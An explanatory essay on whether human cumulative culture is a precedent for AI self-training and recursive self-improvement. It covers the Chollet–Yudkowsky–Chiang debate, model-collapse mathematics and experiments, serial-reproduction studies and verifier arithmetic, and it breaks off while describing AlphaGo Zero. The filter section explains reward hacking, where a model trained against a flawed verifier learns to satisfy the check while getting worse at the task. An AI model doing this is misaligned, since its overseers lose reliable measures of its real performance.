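# Human civilisation as a self-training system, and what it implies for self-improving machines

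## The comparison and the three conclusions drawn from it

The comparison between human civilisation and self-improving machines starts from the fact that people built up their knowledge without an outside teacher. Each generation learned what earlier generations had found out, added to it and passed it on. The result is usually called cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques beyond what any one person could invent alone. Developers of artificial intelligence now train language models partly on text written by earlier models, which looks to many writers like the same process. Some of them conclude that machines could improve themselves without end and much faster than people did. Others use the same history to argue that self-improvement is slow, or that it happens only in whole societies.

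### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes how the model writes by repeating one step. The model computes scores for the next token from the text so far, a selection rule picks one, and that token is added to the text before the step repeats.

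Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect a huge body of books, web pages and computer code and have the network predict, at each point, which token comes next. If the network gave probability p to the token that really came next, its penalty is −log p, so the penalty is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. An optimisation procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty over a batch of text, and repeats this on the next batch. This process does not label sentences as true or false. The network gets better at continuing text the way people would have continued it, and it picks up grammar, facts and ways of reasoning to the extent that they help with prediction.

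After pretraining, developers fine-tune the network on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, these later stages have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. After training ends, the model can still write out longer chains of reasoning, search the web or save notes to a file, but its weights stay fixed.

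### Self-training and recursive self-improvement

Self-training is training a model on outputs that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. Repeating this produces a lineage, a succession of models in which each learns partly from what its predecessors wrote. A survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describes several recipes. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter removes the bad attempts, and the model trains on the rest, then repeats the process. SPIN has a model play against its previous generation. In Absolute Zero, the model makes up its own reasoning tasks, and an environment that runs programs checks the answers.

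Recursive self-improvement is a stronger notion: a process in which each AI system helps produce a successor that is better at producing further improvements. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing that changes (the model, for instance), Φ is the feedback on how well it did, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. In STaR the model changes every round while the researchers' recipe stays as it was. Recursive self-improvement needs the improver to get better too, and Liu and colleagues warn that a run of better-performing models does not establish that it has. The boundary is blurry in practice, because a stronger model also writes better training examples and so makes the old recipe work better.

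Sunehag offers a usable test, which requires the successor to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains to continue with later successors. A table of solved endgames makes a chess engine play better, while a faster program for computing such tables makes the engine easier to improve.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that almost every technology in human history could qualify under the loosest definition, which is a technology that contributes to its own improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says no system has reached this point, although as of May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent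 of the code added to the company's codebase.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round and quickly takes machines far beyond human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Much of the disagreement over whether civilisation already improves itself recursively depends on which of these definitions a writer uses.

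### The comparison part by part

In the comparison, people correspond to models. The learner, as distinct from the knowledge it acquires, is the brain in a person and the architecture and training method in a model. Both start with little knowledge. A newborn can learn a language but does not yet speak one, and a network typically starts pretraining with random weights. The comparison fits less well after that, because parents cannot copy what they know into a child, whereas developers can copy a finished model's weights exactly and start training its successor from them.

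Books, tools, spoken language and working practices take the place of training data. Sunehag counts writing, printing and digital networks among the ways in which societies preserve and share accumulated knowledge, so that each contributor has less to redo. The role of human text complicates presenting language models as a second case of learning without a teacher, because a lineage of models begins with an enormous library written by people, while the first humans had none. Anyone looking for new knowledge in a later model therefore has to subtract what that library already contained.

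A generation corresponds to a training round, although human generations overlap and take decades, while a training round can take months or less. People also keep learning throughout their lives. A potter who finds a better glaze one week uses it the next. This is continual learning, in which a system's knowledge and abilities change lastingly as it works, so that later work builds on earlier discoveries. A current model's weights do not change between rounds. If the model works something out in use, the result can be saved in a file for it to read later, but it reaches the weights only if developers include it in the training data for another round.

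Human communities checked their ideas by trying them, sometimes in deliberate experiments but for most of history by living or dying with the consequences. The corresponding check in self-training is a verifier, which is anything that separates good outputs from bad ones, such as an experiment, a proof checker, a game's rules or a judge. The phrase "no outside teacher" needs care because, although nobody gave early farmers the right answer, a failed harvest was still information from outside their own heads. A model that trains on its own unfiltered text gets no such information, so likening it to civilisation leaves out the check.

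### What each conclusion needs

The comparison has two premises. The first is that humanity gained its knowledge by learning from its own earlier products, with no outside teacher. The second is that a lineage of models that trains on its predecessors' outputs also learns from its own earlier products. Writers conclude that a system can gain knowledge with no outside teacher, that it can go on doing so indefinitely, and that machines would do it faster than people did. They often don't distinguish between these three conclusions, although the premises do not support them equally.

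An argument from analogy works if the feature that produced the result in the first case is also present in the second. Birds fly because air moving past their wings holds them up, so an aeroplane can fly without feathers, but adding feathers to an object without wings would not make it fly. A long list of resemblances between civilisation and a lineage of models therefore shows little until someone has worked out which of them produced the result in the human case.

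Humanity is a counterexample to the claim that no system can come to know more than a teacher gave it, and establishing this general possibility requires no analogy to machines. Inferring that a lineage of language models can do the same depends on what made human learning productive. Candidates include contact with the physical world, the ability to form new concepts, and the number and variety of people at work. A given system of models may have each of these fully, partly or not at all.

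The conclusion about duration, that growth can continue without end, is harder to draw from the historical record. Human knowledge has grown, with setbacks, over a long but finite period, and no finite period can contain an example of endless growth. The conclusion needs a further premise, that there will always be more worth finding and that the effort needed to find it will stay within reach.

If machines resembled people in every respect, the analogy would predict that they learn at the human pace. The conclusion that they will learn faster therefore relies on a difference, such as quicker computation or easy copying, while the rest of the argument relies on resemblance. This works only if the things that made humanity slow can be separated from the things that made it succeed, which is far from obvious for experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system might hypothesise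 new physical laws at digital speed, but confirming them would still depend on such things as the rates of chemical reactions and how quickly anyone can move heavy objects.

One can consistently accept the first conclusion and reject the other two. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* lists three requirements for recursive self-improvement: a closed loop in which models produce further models, larger improvements from each model than from the last, and no loss of efficiency as the loop runs. It predicts that models will become central to AI development but that friction will undermine all three assumptions. The growth models in Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same outcome, since a feedback loop can exist but be too weak to keep progress accelerating once people stop adding researchers and computing power.

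### Chollet, Yudkowsky and Chiang

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, published an essay in 2017 under the title "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He was attacking the idea of a "seed AI", a program slightly better than people at solving problems in general, which designs a better version of itself, and so on until human intelligence is far behind. Chollet's answer was that a loop of this kind has been running for a long time. Most human intelligence, on his account, lies outside brains, in language, books, tools and institutions, and people use these to make better ones. Civilisation is therefore already a self-improving system, and it advances, he wrote, at "a roughly linear pace". (Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a reply to the essay, looks at the same history and sees exponential growth.)

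In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet narrows the example to science, which he considers the closest existing thing to a self-improving superhuman AI. Science leads to better technology, including computers and instruments, which in turn speeds up science. He thinks this loop does not explode because no system exists in isolation, and when one part speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck. For instance, as the number of researchers grows, they need more time to keep up with one another. Chollet's intuition is that a self-improving AI would behave the same way, but he is clear that he has not proved it.

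Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase "seed AI", answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He tests Chollet's arguments without trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Chollet had argued that a mind cannot become intelligent apart from the culture it grows up in. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started from a large store of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, learned by playing against itself (self-play), and was far better than any human within three days. Yudkowsky answers the objection that Go is a narrow game and human knowledge is not by saying that civilisation, too, "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since it had no aliens to learn from.

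The phrase "a certain sort of" is broad. In Go, the rules determine who won, immediately and without error, and a program can play millions of games. People learned most of what they know without such scoring. Yudkowsky's reply works well against the claim that a learner must take its knowledge from an existing culture. To extend the argument from Go to reasoning in general, he mostly asks why anyone should suppose a sharp divide between them. The question is reasonable, but he shifts the burden of proof to the other side without showing that no such divide exists.

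Yudkowsky's second objection is to the comparison itself. Chollet reasons that self-improvement is already familiar and so holds no surprises, a fallacy Yudkowsky calls "precedented, therefore harmless". If any process with a positive feedback loop counts as self-improving, civilisation qualifies, but so does a nuclear bomb, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. The slowness of one loop is no evidence about the speed of another that works by a different mechanism. I think it is too hasty to apply the "precedented" label to all of Chollet's case, though.

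Chollet's point about bottlenecks is a reason to expect many kinds of loops to slow down, and it needs a separate answer. The MIRI reply is that intelligent agents look for ways around a bottleneck and often find them, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the Middle Ages.

The writer Ted Chiang used the same history differently in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. In the passage reproduced in Choe Lab's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter?* (2021), he says that simple tools make complex ones possible, and he includes cognitive tools such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates. In his view, people are no more intelligent than they used to be, but they have more of these tools, which help them invent more powerful ones. He writes that recursive self-improvement takes place "not at the level of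 individuals but at the ...".

This objection is fair against a lone program that rewrites its own code, because there is no historical case of a single mind doing the equivalent. It is weaker against a large population of models that share tools and results, since such a population might have the feature that Chiang credits. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) makes roughly this argument. It also treats intelligence as social, and it concludes that the explosion is "already here", in the debates inside reasoning models, in professions where people and AI work together, and in groups of agents that have begun to collaborate at scale.

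### Genetic, cultural and cooperative improvement

All three writers treat the improvement of civilisation as a single process. Genewein and colleagues divide human improvement into three mechanisms and give each a counterpart in AI.

Genetic improvement means improving the instructions for building the learner, which are genes in people and code and blueprints in AI (architectures, optimisers, search algorithms and chip designs). These instructions affect how intelligent a design could become with ideal data and computation, and how efficiently it turns data and computation into ability. Partial examples already exist in automated searches for better network architectures and in AI-assisted chip design. Genewein and colleagues think this mechanism could matter much more for machines than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared, because human genetic evolution has been slow, whereas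 AI systems can have rapid and fine-grained access to their own code.

Cultural, or memetic, improvement works through products of thought that can be reused later to save effort. The human examples are textbooks, encyclopaedias, tools, and scientific and artistic works. The machine examples are software, proofs, papers, simulators, saved notes, and any other text a model generates, particularly if it used a lot of computation to do so. Another model can consult this material while it works, or developers can train the next model on it. Self-training is therefore a form of cultural improvement. AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero, also fits this category because it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games while its design stayed the same.

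The cooperative mechanism is division of labour. Specialists use resources more efficiently, and the savings support a larger group, which has room for specialities that nobody could have made a living from before. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from culture with the example of Einstein, who could have had every relevant book and still not derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. The AI counterpart is a collective of agents that divide up work and reinvest what they save. The match is weak at present because today's agents are often generalists with different prompts, and their gains often come from working in parallel, with little real specialisation. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that will change, and they regard the dynamics of recursive improvement as a whole as poorly understood.

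Once the mechanisms are separated, Chollet's evidence looks narrower than his conclusion. The history of science is a record of cultural and cooperative improvement in a species whose brains hardly changed over the period. It is therefore relevant to self-training with a fixed architecture, but much less informative about systems that redesign their own training. Machines also have a connection between the mechanisms that people lacked, because a cultural product such as a research paper on better training methods can change the learner in the next round. A treatise on memory might have taught its readers to remember more, but their children were still born with the same kind of brain.

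## What happens when knowledge is copied without being checked

The simplest form of self-training is copying, in which each model learns from the previous model's statements without anyone first separating the true ones from the false. People do much the same when they retell a story or teach a technique just as they learned it. Statisticians have worked out what happens to knowledge passed along such a chain of copying, and psychologists have run these chains with volunteers.

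### A bell curve copied a hundred times

Suppose the knowledge is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance σ² (a measure of spread, equal to the average squared distance from the mean). The first learner sees n values from the real distribution and fits a curve to them. The second learner never sees the real values. It draws n new values from the first learner's curve and fits its own curve to those. A third learner does the same with the second learner's curve, and so on.

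Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the curve that makes the observed values most probable. It sets the mean to the sample average x̄ and the variance to

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

On average this comes out slightly too small, because x̄ comes from the same values and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. The expected result is (1 − 1/n)σ². The next learner takes the shrunken curve for the truth and shrinks it again, so after k rounds

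expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ σ²

When n = 100, each round removes 1 per cent of the remaining variance, leaving about 37 per cent of the original after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still goes to zero. Each round now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage. A rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent, for example, leaves 75 per cent of the original variance. The average across chains stays constant only because a few increasingly rare chains have an enormous variance. The mean also drifts, because each learner's average differs slightly from the last one and nothing corrects the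 difference.

Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds this kind of collapse takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so it is slow when samples are large. They also studied a vocabulary in which each learner simply counts how often each word turns up. A word that fails to appear in one round can never return, because its probability is zero from then on. Rare words, and by extension rare knowledge, therefore tend to be lost first. If a word occurred λ times in the original text, the chance that it survives k rounds is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word with 1,000 occurrences is nearly certain to survive 100 rounds, while for one with ten occurrences the guaranteed chance is only about 10 per cent.

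The same arithmetic appears in Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They measure diversity as the chance that two random draws differ, and show that each round of resampling N items multiplies its expected value by exactly 1 − 1/N.

The general theorem behind these cases is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. In a chain of copies, X is the world, Y is one learner's output and Z is the next learner's. A copyist can lose information about the world that the predecessor had, but cannot gain any. Zenil and colleagues add that computation can still reveal consequences already implicit in the data, as factoring a large number does.

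### Why the sampling temperature matters

None of this means that copying must change a model. The rule that selects a language model's next token has a setting called temperature, T. If the model's probability for token i is pᵢ, sampling uses

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1, the model samples tokens with its own probabilities. Suppose a successor trains on an unlimited amount of this text. Zenil and colleagues split the average training penalty into H(Q) + D(Q‖R), where Q is the old model's distribution and R is the new one's. The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which the successor cannot reduce. The second measures how far R is from Q, and it is zero only when they are equal. The best possible successor is therefore identical to its predecessor, however many rounds follow.

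Sampling at a temperature T below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones rarer, and a successor trained on the output learns these sharpened probabilities. Sampling from the successor at the same temperature sharpens them again. After k rounds, the original probabilities have been raised to the power (1/T)ᵏ and rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if two words have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and T = 0.5, one round makes them 69 and 31, a second 84 and 16, and a third 96 and 4. Even unlimited data doesn't prevent this, because the narrowing is caused by the sampling rule, not by chance.

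Real training adds another source of error because a network never fits its data perfectly. A lineage of models can therefore degrade because of small samples, a preference for likely text, or imperfect fitting, and an experiment may well involve all three.

### Collapse in language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported the experiment that made the problem famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, July 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the real one. They trained the next generation of the model on this dataset, and ran each experiment five times.

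Shumailov and colleagues scored the models by perplexity on real text, which is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among 34 tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any original data, performance worsened by what they describe as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation was also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance worsened only slightly.

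The decay is easier to see in the samples. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but recognisable architectural history. The next generation's text placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and by the fifth generation the text was about something translated into more than 100 languages. Later generations produced more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, but also a growing tail of text it would never have produced, so the models were losing variety and introducing errors at the same time.

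It is less clear how far this carries over to other systems. The experiment generated text with beam search, which here kept only the five most probable continuations at each step. That favours likely text from the first round on, much as a low temperature does, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the decay came from copying itself. The model was also tiny by present standards.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, repeated the exercise with larger models, the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. When it wrote without a prompt, the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger. Training on a billion tokens of real text with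 the same settings raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger model's unchanged, so the training procedure alone didn't cause the drop.

Selecting text by how probable the model found it did not raise the score above its starting level. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported successes in self-improvement depend on pipelines designed by people, which bring in intelligence from outside. That is plausible, but their experiments did not include such a pipeline. They do show that a capable model gets slightly worse with each round of unchecked copying, though a loss of a point or two over three rounds is far from a decline into gibberish.

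### Keeping the old data

In the bell-curve chain, every generation discards the previous data. Libraries keep old material, and training sets mostly do too. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two practices in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from machines. Each model generated a new collection of the same size. In one arm of the experiment, this replaced the previous data. In the other, it was added to a growing pool that still held the originals.

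Error on the original kind of text rose from round to round at every model size with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. The accumulating models had trained on more text, which could explain the difference, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the old data with a wholly synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. Performance still got worse, though more slowly. As the calculation above suggests, error under replacement rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Accumulation worked less well for images. A lineage of face generators that kept all its data still lost details such as glasses, and its error rose slowly.

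For the mathematics, they turned to linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the expected error of the first fit, made from real data alone. After k rounds the errors are

replacing: k × E

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × E, which is always less than (π²/6) × E ≈ 1.645E

If E is the error added by one round of noise, the error after 100 rounds is 100E when each round's data replaces the last, but about 1.63E when the data accumulates. Every round brings fresh noise, and under replacement it adds up in full. In a growing pool, the batch from round i is only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by only 1/i as much. Error depends on the square of that shift, so round i adds E/i², and the total stays bounded however many rounds there are.

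Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that the same bound holds for a large family of statistical models when samples are large. They express the bound as efficiency, the share of the original data that would give an equally good estimate without any copying. Someone who starts with 1,000 real observations and keeps everything does at least as well as with about 608 of them, however many rounds follow, while discarding the old data each round leaves the equivalent of 100 after ten rounds.

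However, every term in the sum is positive, so the error never drops below E when data accumulate. Keeping the old data limits the damage from copying, but in this model adding synthetic data never improves on the estimate from the real data alone.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) relaxes the conditions by letting new batches mix real and generated data that the learner can't tell apart. For the bell curve, the paper proves that if all data stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the true value, where n is the size of the first real batch. With n = 100, it stays at or above 98 per cent, even if no more real data arrive. If each new batch replaces the last, it falls to 37 per cent after 100 rounds.

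If real data keep arriving, the estimate can recover completely. For each round, Turgeman and Tirer multiply the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of the whole pool. They show that the estimate converges to the truth exactly when the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. Any fixed share of real data is enough, even one item in a thousand. If batches are of equal size, the real share can even shrink towards zero, as long as it does so slowly. A decline like 1/log t, where t is the number of the round, is slow enough, but 1/√t is too fast. In practice, recovery may take very long, because convergence slows once generated items exceed half of each new batch, and it can become arbitrarily slow.

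Zenil and colleagues reach a similar result in a simpler model, where each generation is a weighted average of the real distribution and its predecessor. They present it as a correction, because the claim that the share of outside data must stay above some fixed minimum was too strong. They now argue only that "closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement operator". They explicitly do not claim to prove that self-improvement is impossible, and their thesis allows for it once something other than imitation enters the loop.

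Other results look gloomier. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can still leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. Much of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, whereas strong collapse means that progress stalls as the dataset grows. A lineage of models can easily avoid the first and still suffer the second, and anyone hoping for continued self-improvement should worry about both.

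A bounded error also doesn't guarantee variety across models. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral wrote one-sentence forecasts about Bitcoin after reading from a shared pool, which started with 20 posts written by people. The models' answers were added to the pool and nothing was deleted, yet after 60 rounds all three models gave nearly the same sentence. Their weights never changed, and some convergence was to be expected because each model read half of the same pool every round. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) did study training, and found that models picked up knowledge from one another's private data but also grew more alike.

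### Chains of people

Psychologists studied the human version long before anyone trained a language model. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described a method called serial reproduction, in which one person reads a story and writes it down from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. The best-known story he used was a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts". As people passed it along, it grew shorter, and details that were strange to his English readers disappeared or turned into familiar ones. He also used drawings, and in one series an owl became a cat.

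The owl did not dissolve into random lines. It turned into something that the people copying it found natural to draw. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish gave a mathematical account of this tendency in 2007. They imagined a chain of learners who each hear some sentences, work out which language probably produced them, and then speak to the next learner. Each learner starts with the same prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages before hearing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

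P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

where h is a language and d is what the learner heard. The learner then picks a language at random according to these updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain converges to the prior, provided that it can get from any language to any other. In the long run, the chance of finding a given language depends only on what the learners were inclined to believe at the outset, and the first speaker's language makes no difference.

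Suppose that the languages at some point in the chain occur with their prior probabilities. The data then occur with probability P(d), and the next learner ends up with language h with probability Σ P(h | d) P(d), summed over all possible data, which equals P(h). The languages therefore keep their prior probabilities from one learner to the next, and a standard theorem on random processes completes the proof.

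Suppose each learner in a chain must infer which of two languages, A or B, the previous speaker uses, starting with a prior of 80 per cent for A. Each learner hears one word, which indicates the speaker's language correctly nine times out of ten. If the first speaker uses B, the next learner settles on A with a probability of 37 per cent, the one after that with 57 per cent, and the tenth with almost exactly 80 per cent. The probability also ends at 80 per cent if the first speaker uses A. The chain therefore loses the information about the first speaker's language, even though no learner reasons badly.

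Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the idea with volunteers in the same year. Participants learned how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, and their answers became the lessons for the next person in the chain. The chains started from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Most ended with a rising line, the relationship people seem to expect.

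Copying can also create order. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Simon Kirby and colleagues taught volunteers an "alien" language. Each moving, coloured shape had a random string of letters as its name, and the names one participant remembered became the language taught to the next. Within a few generations, a handful of strings named all the shapes. Every shape that moved horizontally, for instance, was called "tuge". Without anyone planning it, the language had become far easier to learn, but it could no longer express a shape's colour.

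A language benefits from being easy to learn, but that isn't enough for a recipe or a map, because a version that is easy to remember may still be wrong.

### Why culture did not collapse

Human culture has grown even though each generation learns from what earlier generations produced, so model collapse does not prove that systems trained on their predecessors' output must degrade. But human history is not evidence that unfiltered self-training works, either. Bartlett's volunteers had the same kind of brains that produced science, and they lost information when they only copied.

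A society may forget slowly partly because it keeps older knowledge alongside newer copies. A library does this, much like a growing pool of training data, and so, to some extent, does a village where grandparents are still alive to correct the parents. But keeping old knowledge can't explain how a society comes to know more than its ancestors did, since copies contain no information about the world that the originals lacked.

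Something besides copying must have been involved, and the obvious candidate is that people used what they copied. Failures in use, like the early farmers' lost harvests, bring in data from outside the chain of copies. Turgeman and Tirer's result suggests that even a small supply of such data can keep a tradition from drifting, although their proof concerns a fixed bell curve, not a growing body of skills. Failure also determines which versions get copied at all, as a verifier does in self-training. The protection isn't complete, and small populations have sometimes lost skills.

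Kirby and colleagues came close to isolating this effect. In a second experiment they kept the same task, but whenever several scenes shared a name, they removed all but one of those scenes before passing the language on. This time the language kept its distinctions and developed parts that people could recombine. Names for blue objects began with "l-", and names for bouncing ones ended in "-plo". The participants were still only trying to remember what they had been taught, and most would not have known that anyone was filtering their answers.

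## How checking turns self-produced material into new knowledge

The filter in Kirby's second experiment only removed duplicate names. With most filters in human history, people compared an idea with the world and learned something nobody had known before.

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Finding out which of six remedies works best takes at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. That is very little information, but nobody could have got it by rereading the medical books of the time, which recommended many different cures.

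Failures also brought in information. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge followed the accepted theory of suspension bridges, but four months after the bridge opened in 1940, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted the deck until it fell. Designers then began to test models of new bridges in wind tunnels. People learned from bad harvests and deaths from poisonous plants in the same way, without anyone planning a test. Although humanity had no outside teacher, it always got information from the world around it.

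A language model can also gain outside information by training on text from earlier models, even if they wrote every word of it. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), the essayist Gwern points out that people select, edit and correct what models write. Picking the best of 1,024 outputs adds at most 10 bits of information, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A comment that points out a mistake can be especially valuable. A model's answer may also draw on private documents that no other model will see.

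### Computation stored for reuse

In mathematics and board games, the gain comes from working out what the rules imply and keeping the result. The rules of Go already determine the best moves in every position, so a player who thinks for longer receives no new information about the game. For more than three centuries, tables of logarithms saved astronomers and navigators hours of arithmetic, even though every entry followed from a definition.

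Gwern uses this distinction against the argument from the data-processing inequality, under which a copy can't hold more information about the world than its original. The inequality ignores limits on computation. A real learner can't work out everything its data imply, so what it learns also depends on how much computation has been done. Gwern's example is a language model that trains on games played by Stockfish, a chess engine that searches huge numbers of positions. The rules of chess already contain all the information in those games, but the model learns to play well and quickly without searching. Training has stored some of the engine's computation in the model's weights.

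The same can work with a model's own output. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, and a perfect checker identifies the correct answers. In 16 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent. If the next model trains on the successes and learns them fully, it can do in one attempt what took its predecessor 16, and can use its own 16 attempts on something harder. Gwern's argument is about what is possible in principle, and he notes that language models currently lack a way to improve without limit by using more computation, as a chess program can by searching more of the game tree.

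### The arithmetic of a filter

Few checkers are perfect. A verifier's true-positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Bayes' rule gives the effect of one round of filtering:

odds that a kept answer is right = odds before filtering × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

If 10 per cent of a model's answers are right, the odds that any one answer is right are 1 to 9. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 18, to 2 to 1, so 67 per cent of the answers it keeps are right. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones multiplies the odds by only 1.8, so 17 per cent of the answers it keeps are right. Both verifiers keep the same number of right answers, but the second keeps ten times as many wrong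 ones.

If the next model is right as often as the answers it trained on, and the verifier's rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds again. The last column of the table shows what happens when those rates change.

| Round | Rates 0.9 and 0.05 | Rates 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.05 at first, errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 97% | 26% | 67% |
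| 3 | 99.8% | 39% | 67% |

The careless verifier reaches 68 per cent after five rounds, about what the strict one achieves in one, so a weak check can help a lot if people apply it often enough. A verifier's mistakes matter more on hard problems, where few attempts are right. If one attempt in a million is right and the verifier accepts one in every thousand wrong answers, fewer than one in a thousand of the accepted answers will be right.

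These figures assume that the successor reproduces the mix of answers it trained on, that its success carries over to new problems, and that the new problems are no harder than the old ones. They also assume that error rates stay constant, which is the least safe assumption because training removes the mistakes the verifier can catch and leaves the others.

Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 100 are right, 850 are wrong in ways the verifier always catches, and 50 are wrong in a way it cannot distinguish from being right. It accepts 90 per cent of both the right answers and those 50, which gives 90 right answers and 45 wrong ones. The false-positive rate is 0.05 and accuracy is 67 per cent, exactly as before. In the next round, however, all the remaining mistakes are undetectable, so the false-positive rate rises to 0.9, the multiplier is 1, and accuracy stays at 67 per cent permanently. If the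 verifier scores some wrong answers higher than right ones, further training makes the model worse while its scores keep rising. This is called reward hacking: the system learns to satisfy the check instead of doing the task.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, if each judge is independently wrong 20 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 10 per cent of the time and a majority vote of eleven about 1 per cent. Eleven judges who all make the same mistakes are still wrong 20 per cent of the time.

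Kellogg's *Recursive Improvement* describes a 2025 experiment in which a model wrote its own problems and answers. A majority vote removed the doubtful ones, and the model trained on the rest before moving on to slightly harder problems, such as multiplying longer numbers. Without this filter, performance held up for a couple of rounds but had collapsed by the tenth. Kellogg notes that the method needs problems that have clear answers and can be made harder in small steps, and a model that already has the basic skill.

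### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) combined an exact verifier with stored computation. Its neural network takes a Go position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

To choose a move, the program looks ahead. It runs 1,600 simulated lines of play from the current position, and at each step of a line it picks the move a with the highest value of

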